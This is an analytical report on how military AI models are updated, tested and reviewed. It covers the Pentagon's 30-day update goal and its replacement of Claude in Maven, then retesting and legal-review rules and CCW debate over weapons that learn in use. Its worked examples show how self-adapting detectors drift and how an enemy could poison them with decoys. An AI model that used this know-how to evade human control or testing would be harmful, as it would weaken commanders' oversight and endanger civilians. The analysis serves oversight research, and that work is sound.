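AMMO's engineers decide when a model needs retraining, but updates to the general-purpose models that the Pentagon buys from companies such as OpenAI and Google follow the supplier's release schedule. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, tied updates to those releases in an AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

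Hegseth argued that commercial models are improving at unprecedented speed, so a force that relies on versions "months or years old" gives up an advantage. He also argued that military AI is a race that the side that learns faster will win. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

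The first part is persuasive for language models. New releases tend to be better at a wide range of tasks, and Michael has remarked that the leading company changes every month, or maybe every week. It has little bearing on vision models, because suppliers' release dates are unrelated to when an enemy changes the look of its equipment, for example by repainting its trucks. Hegseth's second argument is closer to the Ukrainian one, and the memo calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". But a general-purpose model that arrives within 30 days, though probably more capable than the one it replaces, has usually not been adapted to any enemy.

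The 30 days start at a model's public release, so they have to cover security approval, installation, and any testing the Pentagon does on its own tasks. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that officials must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding. Having several suppliers adds to the work, because if four companies each released a major model every three months, a new one would arrive about every three weeks, before the 30 days for the previous one had ended.

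Hegseth ordered progress to be measured by deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. Usage is easy to count but is a weak sign of success, because people can use a model heavily and still trust it when they should not. The effect on missions would be far more informative, but measuring it would require staff to trace a bad decision back to a specific model version.

Users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal for AI tools, can at least learn the version from official announcements. In April the department announced the addition of Gemini for Government 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, as Salcedo reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026). Users can tell from a version number that something has changed, but they still have to find out for themselves which of their old precautions no longer apply.

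### Removing Claude from Maven

The Pentagon replaced Claude, the language model inside Maven, in 2026 because of a dispute over contract terms, not its accuracy. Palantir had brought Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to any lawful use, wording that Hegseth's January memo required in all AI contracts within 180 days. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, Fortune (2026) reported in March. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

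Michael told reporters on 10 September that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved to other models "months ago" and that about 90% of the classified systems had also moved (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report reprinted by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Sankar said on 11 October that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

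In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called it simple to remove one model and install another. Michael, however, said that connecting a new supplier to classified systems takes a lot of work. They were probably describing different stages. Changing the model behind a menu is quick once a supplier has passed the security reviews, but the reviews are slow, and so is rebuilding the tools written around the old model. The 30-day goal is therefore much more realistic for a new version from an approved supplier than for a new supplier.

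Users learned early that Claude would be withdrawn. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs a Marine Corps data project called Dynamis, told Janes on 20 March that the department had "recently issued guidance that we're not going to be using Claude AI models", as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. His remark does not show whether anyone told users how the replacements would differ, such as which kinds of report they summarise badly or which questions lead them to invent an answer.

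Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, warned in March that operators would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. Each model fails in its own way, and people who had used Claude for months had learned by trial and error which answers to check twice. She considered the risk of over-reliance slightly higher in the early stages. Her forecast relies on a plausible account of how people learn, not on measurements from Maven.

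The evidence from officials points the other way but is hardly stronger. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Michael said Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Sankar's company supplies the platform, and Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so both had reasons to describe the move as a success. Their statements also concern interruptions and preferences rather than accuracy. Users can like a faster, more fluent model and still miss its errors, and a bad summary that no one catches would not be recognised as an operational impact.

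Early testing seems to have had a similar limit. From the start of March, the Pentagon had 25 "power users" try Claude's rivals to see which they favoured, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Experts are well placed to judge whether a model can do the work, but they are a poor sample for predicting what tens of thousands of ordinary users will fail to notice.

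Still, this change was unusually visible. It was in the news for months, the new model had a different name, and Maven users had reason to be wary of it. The updates needed to meet the 30-day goal would usually be less noticeable. A new version from the same supplier keeps the same name and answers in much the same style, so users have less reason to start checking again. In the portrait-matching experiment, people couldn't tell when the software had switched between two versions of one company's model. This replacement may therefore have been the easier kind, because everyone knew that the old habits were out of date.

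According to Sankar, the new arrangement also lets people who build AI applications on the platform choose which model each application uses. Michael rightly sees this variety as protection against depending on one company that might fall behind. But two officers can also put the same question to two applications and get answers with different weaknesses, perhaps without knowing that the applications use different models.

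In March, Kahn described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot than an independent agent, with no connection to weapons, so a bad answer could have no effect unless a person acted on it. The Pentagon's Agent Network project aims to put AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, into command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Replacing a model would then change what the software does between human checks, and users would have fewer chances to learn the new model's mistakes by reading its answers.

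## The case for freezing each version and testing it again after every change

When the Pentagon took Claude out of Maven, much of what users and testers had learned about Claude's mistakes stopped being useful. Supporters of freezing each version believe the same thing happens, less visibly, whenever developers change a weapon's software. They consider a changed weapon untested and think whoever changed it must show that it still works before a unit relies on it.

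Supporters of retesting every version need not oppose frequent updates. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct dangerous behaviour soon after someone discovers it. Supporters object to issuing a new version based on the previous version's test results.

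### Why old test results do not carry over

Suppose testers send a drone at 200 targets and it attacks the wrong object twice. That result applies only to the weights, threshold and type of chip they tested. If a programmer rewrites a few lines of ordinary code that control the drone's speed on its final approach, a colleague can trace which functions use those lines and repeat only the flights they affect. Nobody can narrow the retest this way after a neural network is retrained, because reading the new weights doesn't show which scenes it will now classify differently.

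The Department of Defense manual on operational tests of AI-enabled systems requires testers to allow for the fact that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. When a developer adds pictures of zebra-striped trucks and trains again, some differences between the versions therefore come from the new pictures and others from chance. The manual also requires testers to consider what happens when developers compress a model to fit a different device. By the same reasoning, a drone maker who tests a model on a workstation and ships a compressed copy has shipped an untested version.

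An overall score can hide errors that an update introduces. If the old detector was right on 900 of 1,000 test images and the new one is right on 930, developers may have corrected 30 errors and introduced none, or corrected 70 and introduced 40. The 40 new errors might be on blurred images that no pilot would care about, or they might all be on trucks parked beside one kind of building.

By this argument, old test results are not enough to judge a new version, but they are still useful. Two versions trained on mostly the same images will agree on most scenes, and testers who know where version 7 failed know where to look first in version 8. Calling every update "untested" is therefore an exaggeration, but it is a defensible default because a developer usually can't tell in advance which update will behave very differently. The manual takes roughly this position, requiring test plans to identify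 what has changed in a system's performance and how the changes relate to earlier tests.

Operators' knowledge is also specific to a version of the system. The manual requires testers to evaluate how well a user can predict the system's actions, and whether the user can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. A pilot's ability to predict the old tracker is weak evidence that they can predict the new one, and testers can get better evidence only from flights with the new one.

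### Anticipating what a weapon will do

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive. Commanders can't meet either duty without some idea of what their weapon will do. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) is a provisional set of agreed formulations from the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The text prohibits their use if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

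It adds that states should ensure that the people responsible for using such a weapon can adequately anticipate its effects. A developer's confidence in version 8 does not help a commander who has seen only version 7's results and does not know that the software changed overnight. The commander may guess version 8's effects correctly, but that guess is based on evidence about version 7.

The legal argument makes retesting more than an engineering preference, but it doesn't by itself justify a full retest after every patch. The law requires good grounds for expecting a weapon to behave a certain way, but it doesn't require certainty. Artillery officers, for example, fire shells knowing only how widely they tend to scatter. After a small change, a short test may provide good enough grounds.

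Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised a different danger in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. If a hastily fielded system attacked friendly troops or local civilians, an allied country could restrict American bases or flights over its territory, which would give an adversary a reason to manipulate the system into such an attack. Gallego cited no case of this and asked whether the department had assessed the possibility. His reasoning is sound, though, because an enemy who experiments with paint and decoys may find a new version's faults before the force that fields it does.

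### What triggers a new test under American rules

Under the directive, once an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The rule sets no minimum size of change, so it covers a lowered threshold as well as a new model. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how the rule applies.

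Testers must look in particular for new "operating states", roughly the modes a system can be in, such as searching, tracking or attacking. Each new or revised state gets additional tests, as the director instructs. A change in how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system.

The vocabulary of states and transitions suits hand-written software better than neural networks. A system with a retrained detector still searches, tracks and attacks, so its list of states is unchanged, but different scenes now make it move from searching to attacking. Depending on how strict they are, testers could treat this as a changed transition that requires a full retest or as the same system with a better detector.

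A narrower rule covers autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals anew if any of the following "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of their decision:

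- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy

The directive does not define "substantially." It exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

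The imaginary pilot's drone would not need the senior review. American rules would class it as semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the truck and the software only steers towards it, so a new tracker would need appropriate testing but no new signatures. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover Maven's vision models. If so, a new model could change the boxes on thousands of screens without the test that the directive would require for a new seeker on a single type of drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and directs other weapons without an operator's intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon system.

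The manual on operational tests applies more widely because it covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons. It requires each program manager to write the criteria that will start new operational tests after fielding, rather than setting a fixed trigger. Criteria written for one system can be more exact than a general rule, such as retesting after any retraining or any loss of five percentage points. However, the person responsible for delivering the system also writes the rule that could delay it. The director of operational test and evaluation approves test plans for programs on an oversight list, which limits this problem for the largest systems.

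The manual does not cover generative AI, because in December 2024 the Pentagon considered the test procedures for it immature. It therefore did not cover the replacement of Claude in Maven, and it does not cover the language models that are supposed to arrive within 30 days of release.

For the systems it does cover, the manual makes retesting harder to game. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. Otherwise a developer who retrains against the same test pictures ten times will probably see the score rise even if the detector is no better in the field. The independent set should also grow over time and include examples unlike those in training. New paint and camouflage would be obvious additions.

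### The revision due in September 2026

The Pentagon may soon have to replace some of these rules. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year, CSIS reports. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending on 24 July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to be public as of early December. The 2023 version is therefore the best available guide to what triggers a test.

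Gallego's letter warned against a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation", and pointed to the memorandum's stated aim of eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Pentagon could still keep the duty to test every change in the new text and speed up the work with automated tools, which the 2023 text already requires testers to use whenever feasible. It could instead narrow the duty to changes that someone judges substantial, in which case who makes that judgment would matter more than the wording.

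Yearly review would at least let testers report which changes had caused trouble. But the directive and the manual are department policy, not statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of them without waiting for a revision.

### Britain and civil aviation

Britain's main rule is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Its cover note gives equal weight to embracing AI "at pace" and assuring Parliament and the public that the armed forces are adopting it safely. For systems already in use, CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* quotes a requirement to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". This phrase doesn't specify how often to check or how large a drop in performance matters, so a team that checked its detector every month and one that checked once a year could both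 claim to comply.

Monitoring detects a loss of accuracy whatever the cause, so unlike retesting after each change, it can catch drift in a model that nobody has changed. But if monitoring is the only check, it will reveal a bad update only after a unit has used it.

Civil aviation applies freezing most consistently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not models that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI. Airlines can still receive better versions, but the manufacturer must treat each one as a change to an approved design. US regulations class such a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on strength, reliability, operational characteristics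 or anything else that bears on airworthiness.

Aviation thus has a threshold too, but the manufacturer must classify the change, under a regulator's supervision, before passengers fly with it. That seems better than letting whoever wants to field the update decide what "substantially" means. It's less clear that armed forces could move as slowly. An airliner's runway detector can stay accurate for years because nobody disguises runways, as an enemy may disguise military targets. Grounding an aircraft also causes expense and delay, but a brigade that grounds its drones may lose soldiers.

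### When a change needs a new legal review

A test measures what a weapon does, while a legal review determines whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states parties to review any "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, but does not say when an altered weapon becomes new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to such reviews covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons modified after passing a review.

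The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the intended acquisition, procurement or "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it doesn't specify how large a modification must be to require one. Lawyers presumably don't conduct a new review for every patch, and the directive refers them to other department policies for the procedure.

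The CCW expert group's December 2025 text makes review conditional. Under the second paragraph of its fourth part, usually called Box IV, states should ensure that modifications to existing LAWS "are reviewed to ensure compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law) if they have a "significant impact" on the weapon's anticipated effects or on its functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Including anticipated effects is valuable because an update to a drone's warhead fuse or flight speed could increase the danger to people near the target without changing target recognition.

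The text uses "should", and states dispute whether this is enough. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement delivered to the group on 4 March, called for negotiating the text into a legally binding instrument. France reminded delegates in September that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The chair said of another paragraph, which he eventually deleted, that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Box IV avoids part of that risk by placing its recommendations "in addition to" existing legal obligations. It also encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, which Australia has promoted by convening expert meetings such as the one summarised in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

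The wording changed again in 2026. On 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft of the final report and said it now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A later United Nations transcript records that the group adopted its report by consensus the next day. If the adopted clause on modifications follows the chair's usage, a state should now review changes with a "material" impact.

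"Material" may be a slightly better term than "significant". Lawyers often call a fact material if it could alter a decision, and on that reading a modification is material if it could alter the reviewer's answer. "Significant" has no such reference point. Still, an engineer can't tell from either word whether new weights have to go to a lawyer.

### A retrained detector and a lowered threshold

The difficulty is easiest to see with an invented weapon. A drone searches a defined area for military trucks and attacks any vehicle that scores at least 0.6, without a person confirming the target. It fits the CCW description of LAWS, since setting the target type in advance doesn't count as human intervention in the attack. Reviewers approved it based on a test with 1,000 military trucks and 10,000 civilian vehicles, in which it would have attacked 800 trucks and 50 civilian vehicles.

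Engineers now retrain the detector on striped trucks and leave the threshold alone. On the same test it would attack 900 trucks and 45 civilian vehicles, so both totals improve. But the old detector's 50 errors were spread over many kinds of vehicle, while 30 of the retrained detector's 45 errors are ambulances. In a town with a hospital, the anticipated effects are now much worse. The retrained detector should therefore count as a modification with significant impact, though nobody could have known this from the totals or from the engineers' description of the change.

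Suppose instead that the engineers keep the old detector and lower the threshold to 0.5. The drone would attack 880 trucks and 150 civilian vehicles, raising the civilian share of the vehicles it attacks from about 6% to about 15%. This change also qualifies, and more clearly. It is easier to check too, because testers who kept the score of every vehicle in the original test, including those below 0.6, can work out the new totals without running the model or flying the drone again.

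A legal reviewer would normally have less reason to object to a higher threshold. But if the software also uses scores to recognise ambulances and call off attacks, a higher threshold for ambulances makes it recognise fewer of them and call off fewer attacks. Reviewers therefore have to know what a score is used for before they can tell whether it is safer to raise or lower the threshold.

Under American rules, both changes need appropriate testing, and both count as modifications for legal review. It is debatable whether either needs new signatures from the senior officials. The manual defines an algorithm as the process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining changes the model but not the algorithm, so a programme office could claim that the "system algorithms" are the same. But the directive also refers to algorithms that engineers reprogram "on new input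 data", which suggests that retraining does change them. Even if the office won that argument, the enemy's stripes might count as a new countermeasure and so require new signatures. The office has a better argument that the threshold change needs no new signatures, since the algorithm, the mission and the intended target all stay the same. Yet the threshold change leads to the destruction of more civilian vehicles than retraining does.

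If the drone instead showed its detections to a pilot who chose the target, the CCW clause would not apply. The lower threshold would still matter, because a pilot used to one false box in 17 on the screen would now see about one in seven.

The example also shows that any rule based on the size of the impact is circular. Somebody has to test a change to find out whether its impact is significant, so a state that tests only the changes it considers significant will miss changes like the one in the ambulance example. To be workable, the rule has to be read as requiring testers to run a fixed set of test cases after every change, however small, and to send the change to lawyers if the results for any important group differ from before. Civilian vehicles such as ambulances and buses would need their own groups. Testers may not have the staff or hours for this, but most changes would need only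 a short automated run.

### What happens when a frozen model drifts

The main objection to freezing is that a model can become less accurate even if its weights stay the same. CSIS's paper on British procurement says that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. If half the enemy's trucks now have stripes, version 7's test results are out of date even though the software has not changed. A commander who trusts the certificate may be as badly misled as one who trusts an untested update.

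Supporters of freezing can accept this, because American rules already provide for it. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring to identify when changes in the system's design or operational environment call for more testing. When monitoring finds a problem, commanders can restrict the weapon or withdraw it. They might confine the drone to open roads, where it still performs well, or require a pilot to confirm each target. The directive also requires procedures for switching functions off, and the manual requires testers to support ways of returning to earlier versions or safer modes. Returning to an earlier version fixes a bad update but not drift, since the earlier model is usually even more out of date.

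The strength of this reply depends on how the model has drifted. Civilians near the front might start hanging nets over their vans to protect them from drones, and a drone whose detector associates nets with the army would begin to attack the vans. Restricting or withdrawing the drone is then clearly right, and continuing to use it while engineers retrain the model would be reckless. But if the detector has merely stopped recognising enemy trucks painted with stripes, the drone does no additional harm to civilians, and withdrawing it would also prevent attacks on unpainted trucks. An enemy who learned that a fall in accuracy led to automatic withdrawal could force the drone out of use by painting its trucks.

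Withdrawal is least attractive for systems that protect people. If Russia introduces a drone with an unfamiliar engine sound, Ukraine gains nothing by switching off the Zvook microphones, which still recognise the older drones. Its commanders would be better off with a retrained model that testers had checked overnight against stored recordings, even if nobody had tried it on a full network in the field. American policy leaves some room for such choices. The directive states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", and it calls for testing appropriate to the change, which can be much less than repeating every test.

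## The case against weapons that change themselves in use

When conditions change and a frozen model becomes less accurate, a unit has to restrict the weapon's use or wait while engineers retrain the model. A weapon that learned to recognize the enemy's new camouflage during a mission would spare the unit both. Jamming can block a drone's link for receiving updates, and an underwater vehicle may be out of contact for days, so designers might want these devices to adapt on their own.

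Opponents argue that letting a weapon change itself in use removes the people who could catch a bad change. When engineers retrain a model between missions, they choose the data, testers can reject the result, and a technician can restore the old version. If the model learns after activation, the weapon may attack the next vehicle seconds after a change that nobody has seen. Public accounts of Ukraine's drones describe people supplying the new models, so the argument is mostly about weapons that states might build in the future.

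### Learning without labels

Engineers in a laboratory can train a drone's software on labelled pictures, but a drone in flight has none to learn from, because nobody confirms whether the last vehicle belonged to the army or to a farmer. Its designers have to find a substitute for the labels.

One substitute for verified labels is the model's own output. If the detector gives a vehicle a score of 0.9 for "military truck", the software treats that vehicle as a correct example and adjusts the weights so that similar vehicles score higher. This works when the world changes gradually and the high scores are mostly right, as when snow slowly builds up on the trucks. But if the detector gives a bus 0.9, the software trains on the mistake and gives the next bus an even higher score.

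A related method makes the model more decisive by adjusting its weights to lower the entropy of its scores on the current images. Entropy measures indecision, and for a yes-or-no question it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 0.6 has an entropy of about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, while a score of 0.9 has an entropy of about 0.47. But a score of 0.1 has the same entropy as a score of 0.9, so a firm wrong answer lowers entropy as much as a firm right one.

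Learning from results avoids some of this. A robot that picks up a cup can sense that it is holding the cup, and the field-adaptive robots that Singh and colleagues tested stored only cases that ended in success. But a drone can at best register that it reached the vehicle, so it would record a success even if the vehicle was an ambulance.

A drone that updates itself also has far less data to learn from. Ukrainian firms can retrain on millions of annotated frames, whereas a drone that passes six vehicles on a flight gets six new unlabelled examples, perhaps all on one road in the same evening light. An engineer would not release a model retrained on so little data.

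A mild form of this learning is already common. Many simple trackers that lock on to a patch of pixels store a picture of the target and blend a little of each new video frame into it, so that they can follow a truck as it turns. If the truck passes behind a branch, the tracker blends in the branch and may follow the tree instead. The imaginary pilot's old tracker may well have failed at tree lines for this reason. The damage is limited because the learning lasts seconds and concerns one object that a person chose. Opponents worry more about weapons that would use the same approach to decide what counts as a target.

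### Forgetting, decoys and diverging copies

An invented detector, far simpler than a real one, makes the main risks easy to follow. Suppose a drone recognises army trucks by length alone. It stores a typical length of 8 metres and accepts any vehicle within 2 metres of that, so from 6 to 10 metres. After each vehicle it accepts, it moves the typical length a fifth of the way towards that vehicle:

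new typical length = old typical length + 0.2 × (vehicle's length − old typical length)

A 10-metre vehicle raises the typical length to 8.4 metres, so the drone now accepts vehicles of up to 10.4 metres. A 10.4-metre vehicle raises that limit to 10.8 metres. If five vehicles in a row, including these two, are exactly at the limit, the limit reaches 12 metres, the length of an ordinary city bus. No single step raises the limit by more than 40 centimetres, so a rule against large changes would not stop any of these steps.

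The lower limit has moved as well, from 6 metres to 8. The drone now ignores 7-metre trucks that it would have attacked at take-off. Neural networks lose skills in a similar way because the same weights hold the old skill and the new one. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Singh and colleagues measured it in tests on robots.

An enemy who understood the drone could cause these changes deliberately by driving a few long decoys past it, which would teach it to overlook short trucks. A frozen model fooled by decoys works normally again once they are gone, but a model that has learned from them keeps the error. Misleading a real detector this way would be much harder, since it weighs thousands of features and the enemy cannot see how the weights respond. Ordinary traffic would also counteract the decoys, as each 8-metre truck does in the example. But an enemy who captured a working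 drone could experiment on it. Even without an enemy, a road where long civilian lorries are common could spoil the detector.

Learning also makes copies of the same weapon diverge. Ten drones that leave the depot with version 8 may have ten different detectors by evening, because each has learned from different vehicles. Testers who examine one learn little about the other nine, and a pilot who picks up a colleague's drone cannot rely on habits formed on their own drone. Developers could keep the drones alike by making them share what they learn, but then one drone's mistake would spread to all of them.

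If a weapon changed itself in use, its version number would no longer identify what it does, which matters most after a mistaken strike. Investigators would need the weights from the moment of the strike, but a one-way drone destroys them on impact. The draft that the CCW expert group circulated in July 2026 called for traceability as well as predictability, reliability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A weapon that learned in flight could meet the traceability requirement only by recording or transmitting its changes as they happened.

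All these risks grow with the time a weapon stays active. A small strike drone that flies for 20 minutes can learn little, and what it learns is lost when it is destroyed. A ground robot that guards a road for a month, or an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, has far more opportunity to develop behaviour its testers would not recognise.

### What states and institutions want to rule out

The ICRC bases its objection on the judgment a commander must make before an attack. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object it will strike, or exactly when, so the commander has to judge that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. That judgment must allow for foreseeable changes, such as civilians returning to a road. A weapon that alters its own model adds a change that the commander has almost no way to foresee.

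The ICRC objects to weapons that function opaquely, and gives learning after activation as an example. It argues that the resulting lack of control over a weapon's effects may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature, which existing law already prohibits. Its proposed ban would cover unpredictable weapons whatever the cause. It would therefore include a weapon that doesn't learn in use if nobody could explain its behaviour, but might not include a learning weapon whose effects are well understood. This is sensible, because civilians are no safer if an error comes from a weapon that doesn't learn in use, but it leaves states to argue about how much understanding is enough.

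Defenders of adaptive weapons can answer that a frozen model also becomes hard to predict once the enemy repaints its trucks. If learning kept accuracy steady, commanders might foresee the weapon's effects better than they could with a frozen model. This argument is convincing for narrow adjustments, such as a drone compensating for a damaged propeller, and the ICRC's definition excludes autonomy in navigation anyway. It is weak for target recognition, because a detector that trains on its own guesses has no independent check on its accuracy.

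The ban China proposed covers a much more extreme kind of weapon. Its 2018 position paper for the CCW expert group listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons: lethality, a complete absence of human control during the task, no way to switch the device off, indiscriminate effect, and "evolution", meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions in a way that exceeds human expectations. In 2022 China applied the same five to the "unacceptable" weapons it wanted to prohibit, and separated them from "acceptable" ones that people can suspend at any time. If a weapon must have all five, as the lists seem to require, one that learned new targets during use would escape the ban if it could be switched off.

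Germany proposed an even stricter definition in 2018, when it told the group that the ability to learn and develop self-awareness was an indispensable attribute of autonomy. No tester could check a weapon for self-awareness, so a ban based on that definition would have restricted nothing. In 2017, the Netherlands had described autonomous weapons as attacking targets that match predefined criteria. That description implies that people set the criteria, so a weapon that could rewrite them would not fit it.

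The French defence ministry's ethics committee came closer to a rule that an engineer could apply. In 2021 it advised France to renounce lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework of use, particularly the rules for engaging targets, and that can act without a commander assessing the situation. It accepted, under conditions, weapons with autonomous functions that stay inside the framework. By this standard a drone could probably adapt its tracking to bad light, but could not add a new kind of vehicle to its targets.

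None of these positions rules out all learning after release. European aviation regulators come closest, since their guidance covers only models that do not change after release. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI accepts self-learning systems if states keep checking their safety features. A general ban would be awkward to apply to weapons because it would cover simple trackers that update themselves by blending in new video frames. The serious disagreement is over whether a weapon may change which targets it attacks, and who must agree to the change.

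### The clause on mission parameters

In its provisional rolling text of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS wrote that states "should" keep human judgement and control, partly by ensuring that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This includes modification "through real-time machine learning".

The text does not define mission parameters. The drafters probably meant the limits in the preceding item of the list, which cover the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Learning is only one example of how a system might change them. A hand-written program that extended the drone's patrol area when it found no targets would count too.

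On 28 January 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, discussed the text online with observers, who include states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported concerns about the word "significantly" and about AI systems that receive continuous updates. These concerns are connected because a detector that moves its limit by 40 centimetres at a time can end up accepting buses, even though it may never make a significant change.

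The word is also harder to apply here than in the clause on reviewing modifications that people make. Testers can check a retrained model before a unit receives it, but nobody tests a change that a drone makes to itself in flight, so the drone would have to measure how significant the change was.

Diplomats rewrote the clause repeatedly over the following months. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text in June, a draft report in July, additional suggestions from the chair and a revised draft on 3 September, before the final report. The measures moved from paragraph 36 of the July draft to paragraph 38 of the chair's suggestions and, it seems, paragraph 37 of the September draft, before returning to 36 in the final report.

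By its last session, from 31 August to 4 September, the group was discussing wording that barred modification "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human". Israel asked the group to replace those words with "in a way that would violate IHL", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). Its delegate said lawful updates may take place within legal and technical constraints that people set beforehand, with no one involved in real time during the operation.

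Israel's proposal has one real advantage, which is that it would allow good changes, such as a drone learning to recognise ambulances better and breaking off more attacks. A rule that depends on human authorisation would bar these along with the bad ones. The objection about real-time involvement is less persuasive, because the words Israel wanted to remove set no time for the authorisation, and a commander could presumably give it before take-off.

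The larger problem with the proposal is that it would make the clause almost redundant, because using a weapon in a way that violates the law of armed conflict is already unlawful. A requirement for human authorisation can be checked before an attack by asking who approved the change, but whether a modification led to a violation usually becomes clear only afterwards, when someone examines what the weapon destroyed.

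Delegations also disagreed about whether states would have to follow the measures. The ICRC's delegate called them a minimum baseline, all of them required. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted them introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate". Pakistan's delegate, whose government preferred mandatory wording, asked that the group at least not turn the measures into a menu. Norway praised the chair's introduction for making them neither mandatory nor optional. That kind of ambiguity helps delegations agree on a text, but weapons developers can't tell from it whether they must follow the measures.

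Norway read one draft sentence as suggesting that a decision before activation is enough. The sentence allowed people to exercise control indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway's delegate argued that a prior decision will not always be enough, because attackers have a duty of constant care and must reassess as circumstances change. Singapore doubted that people could intervene at all in air defence, where they may have only seconds. Both arguments seem sound, and both concerns are easier to meet with a frozen weapon than with one that learns in use, because the weapon that fires is at least the one people judged before activation.

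The chair's switch to "material" on 3 September also applied to this measure, apparently numbered 37(d) at the time, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. Even with the new word, someone still has to notice the modification.

The next day, before the group adopted the report, Türkiye gave its interpretation of paragraph 36(d). According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. This suggests that the adopted clause still depends on human authorisation and that Israel's replacement was not accepted. But negotiators kept working on the report until late that evening, so its exact wording may differ from the drafts that delegates quoted.

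### Which changes the clause would stop

The three wordings give quite different results when applied to particular changes to a drone that searches for military trucks and attacks them without human approval. Opponents of weapons that change themselves sometimes speak as if one rule could cover every kind of rapid updating.

| Change | "Without human intervention" (December 2025) | "Executed or authorized by a human" | Israel's test of legality |
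|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the detector every fortnight and load it between flights | Not covered, since people make the change | Not covered | Not covered |
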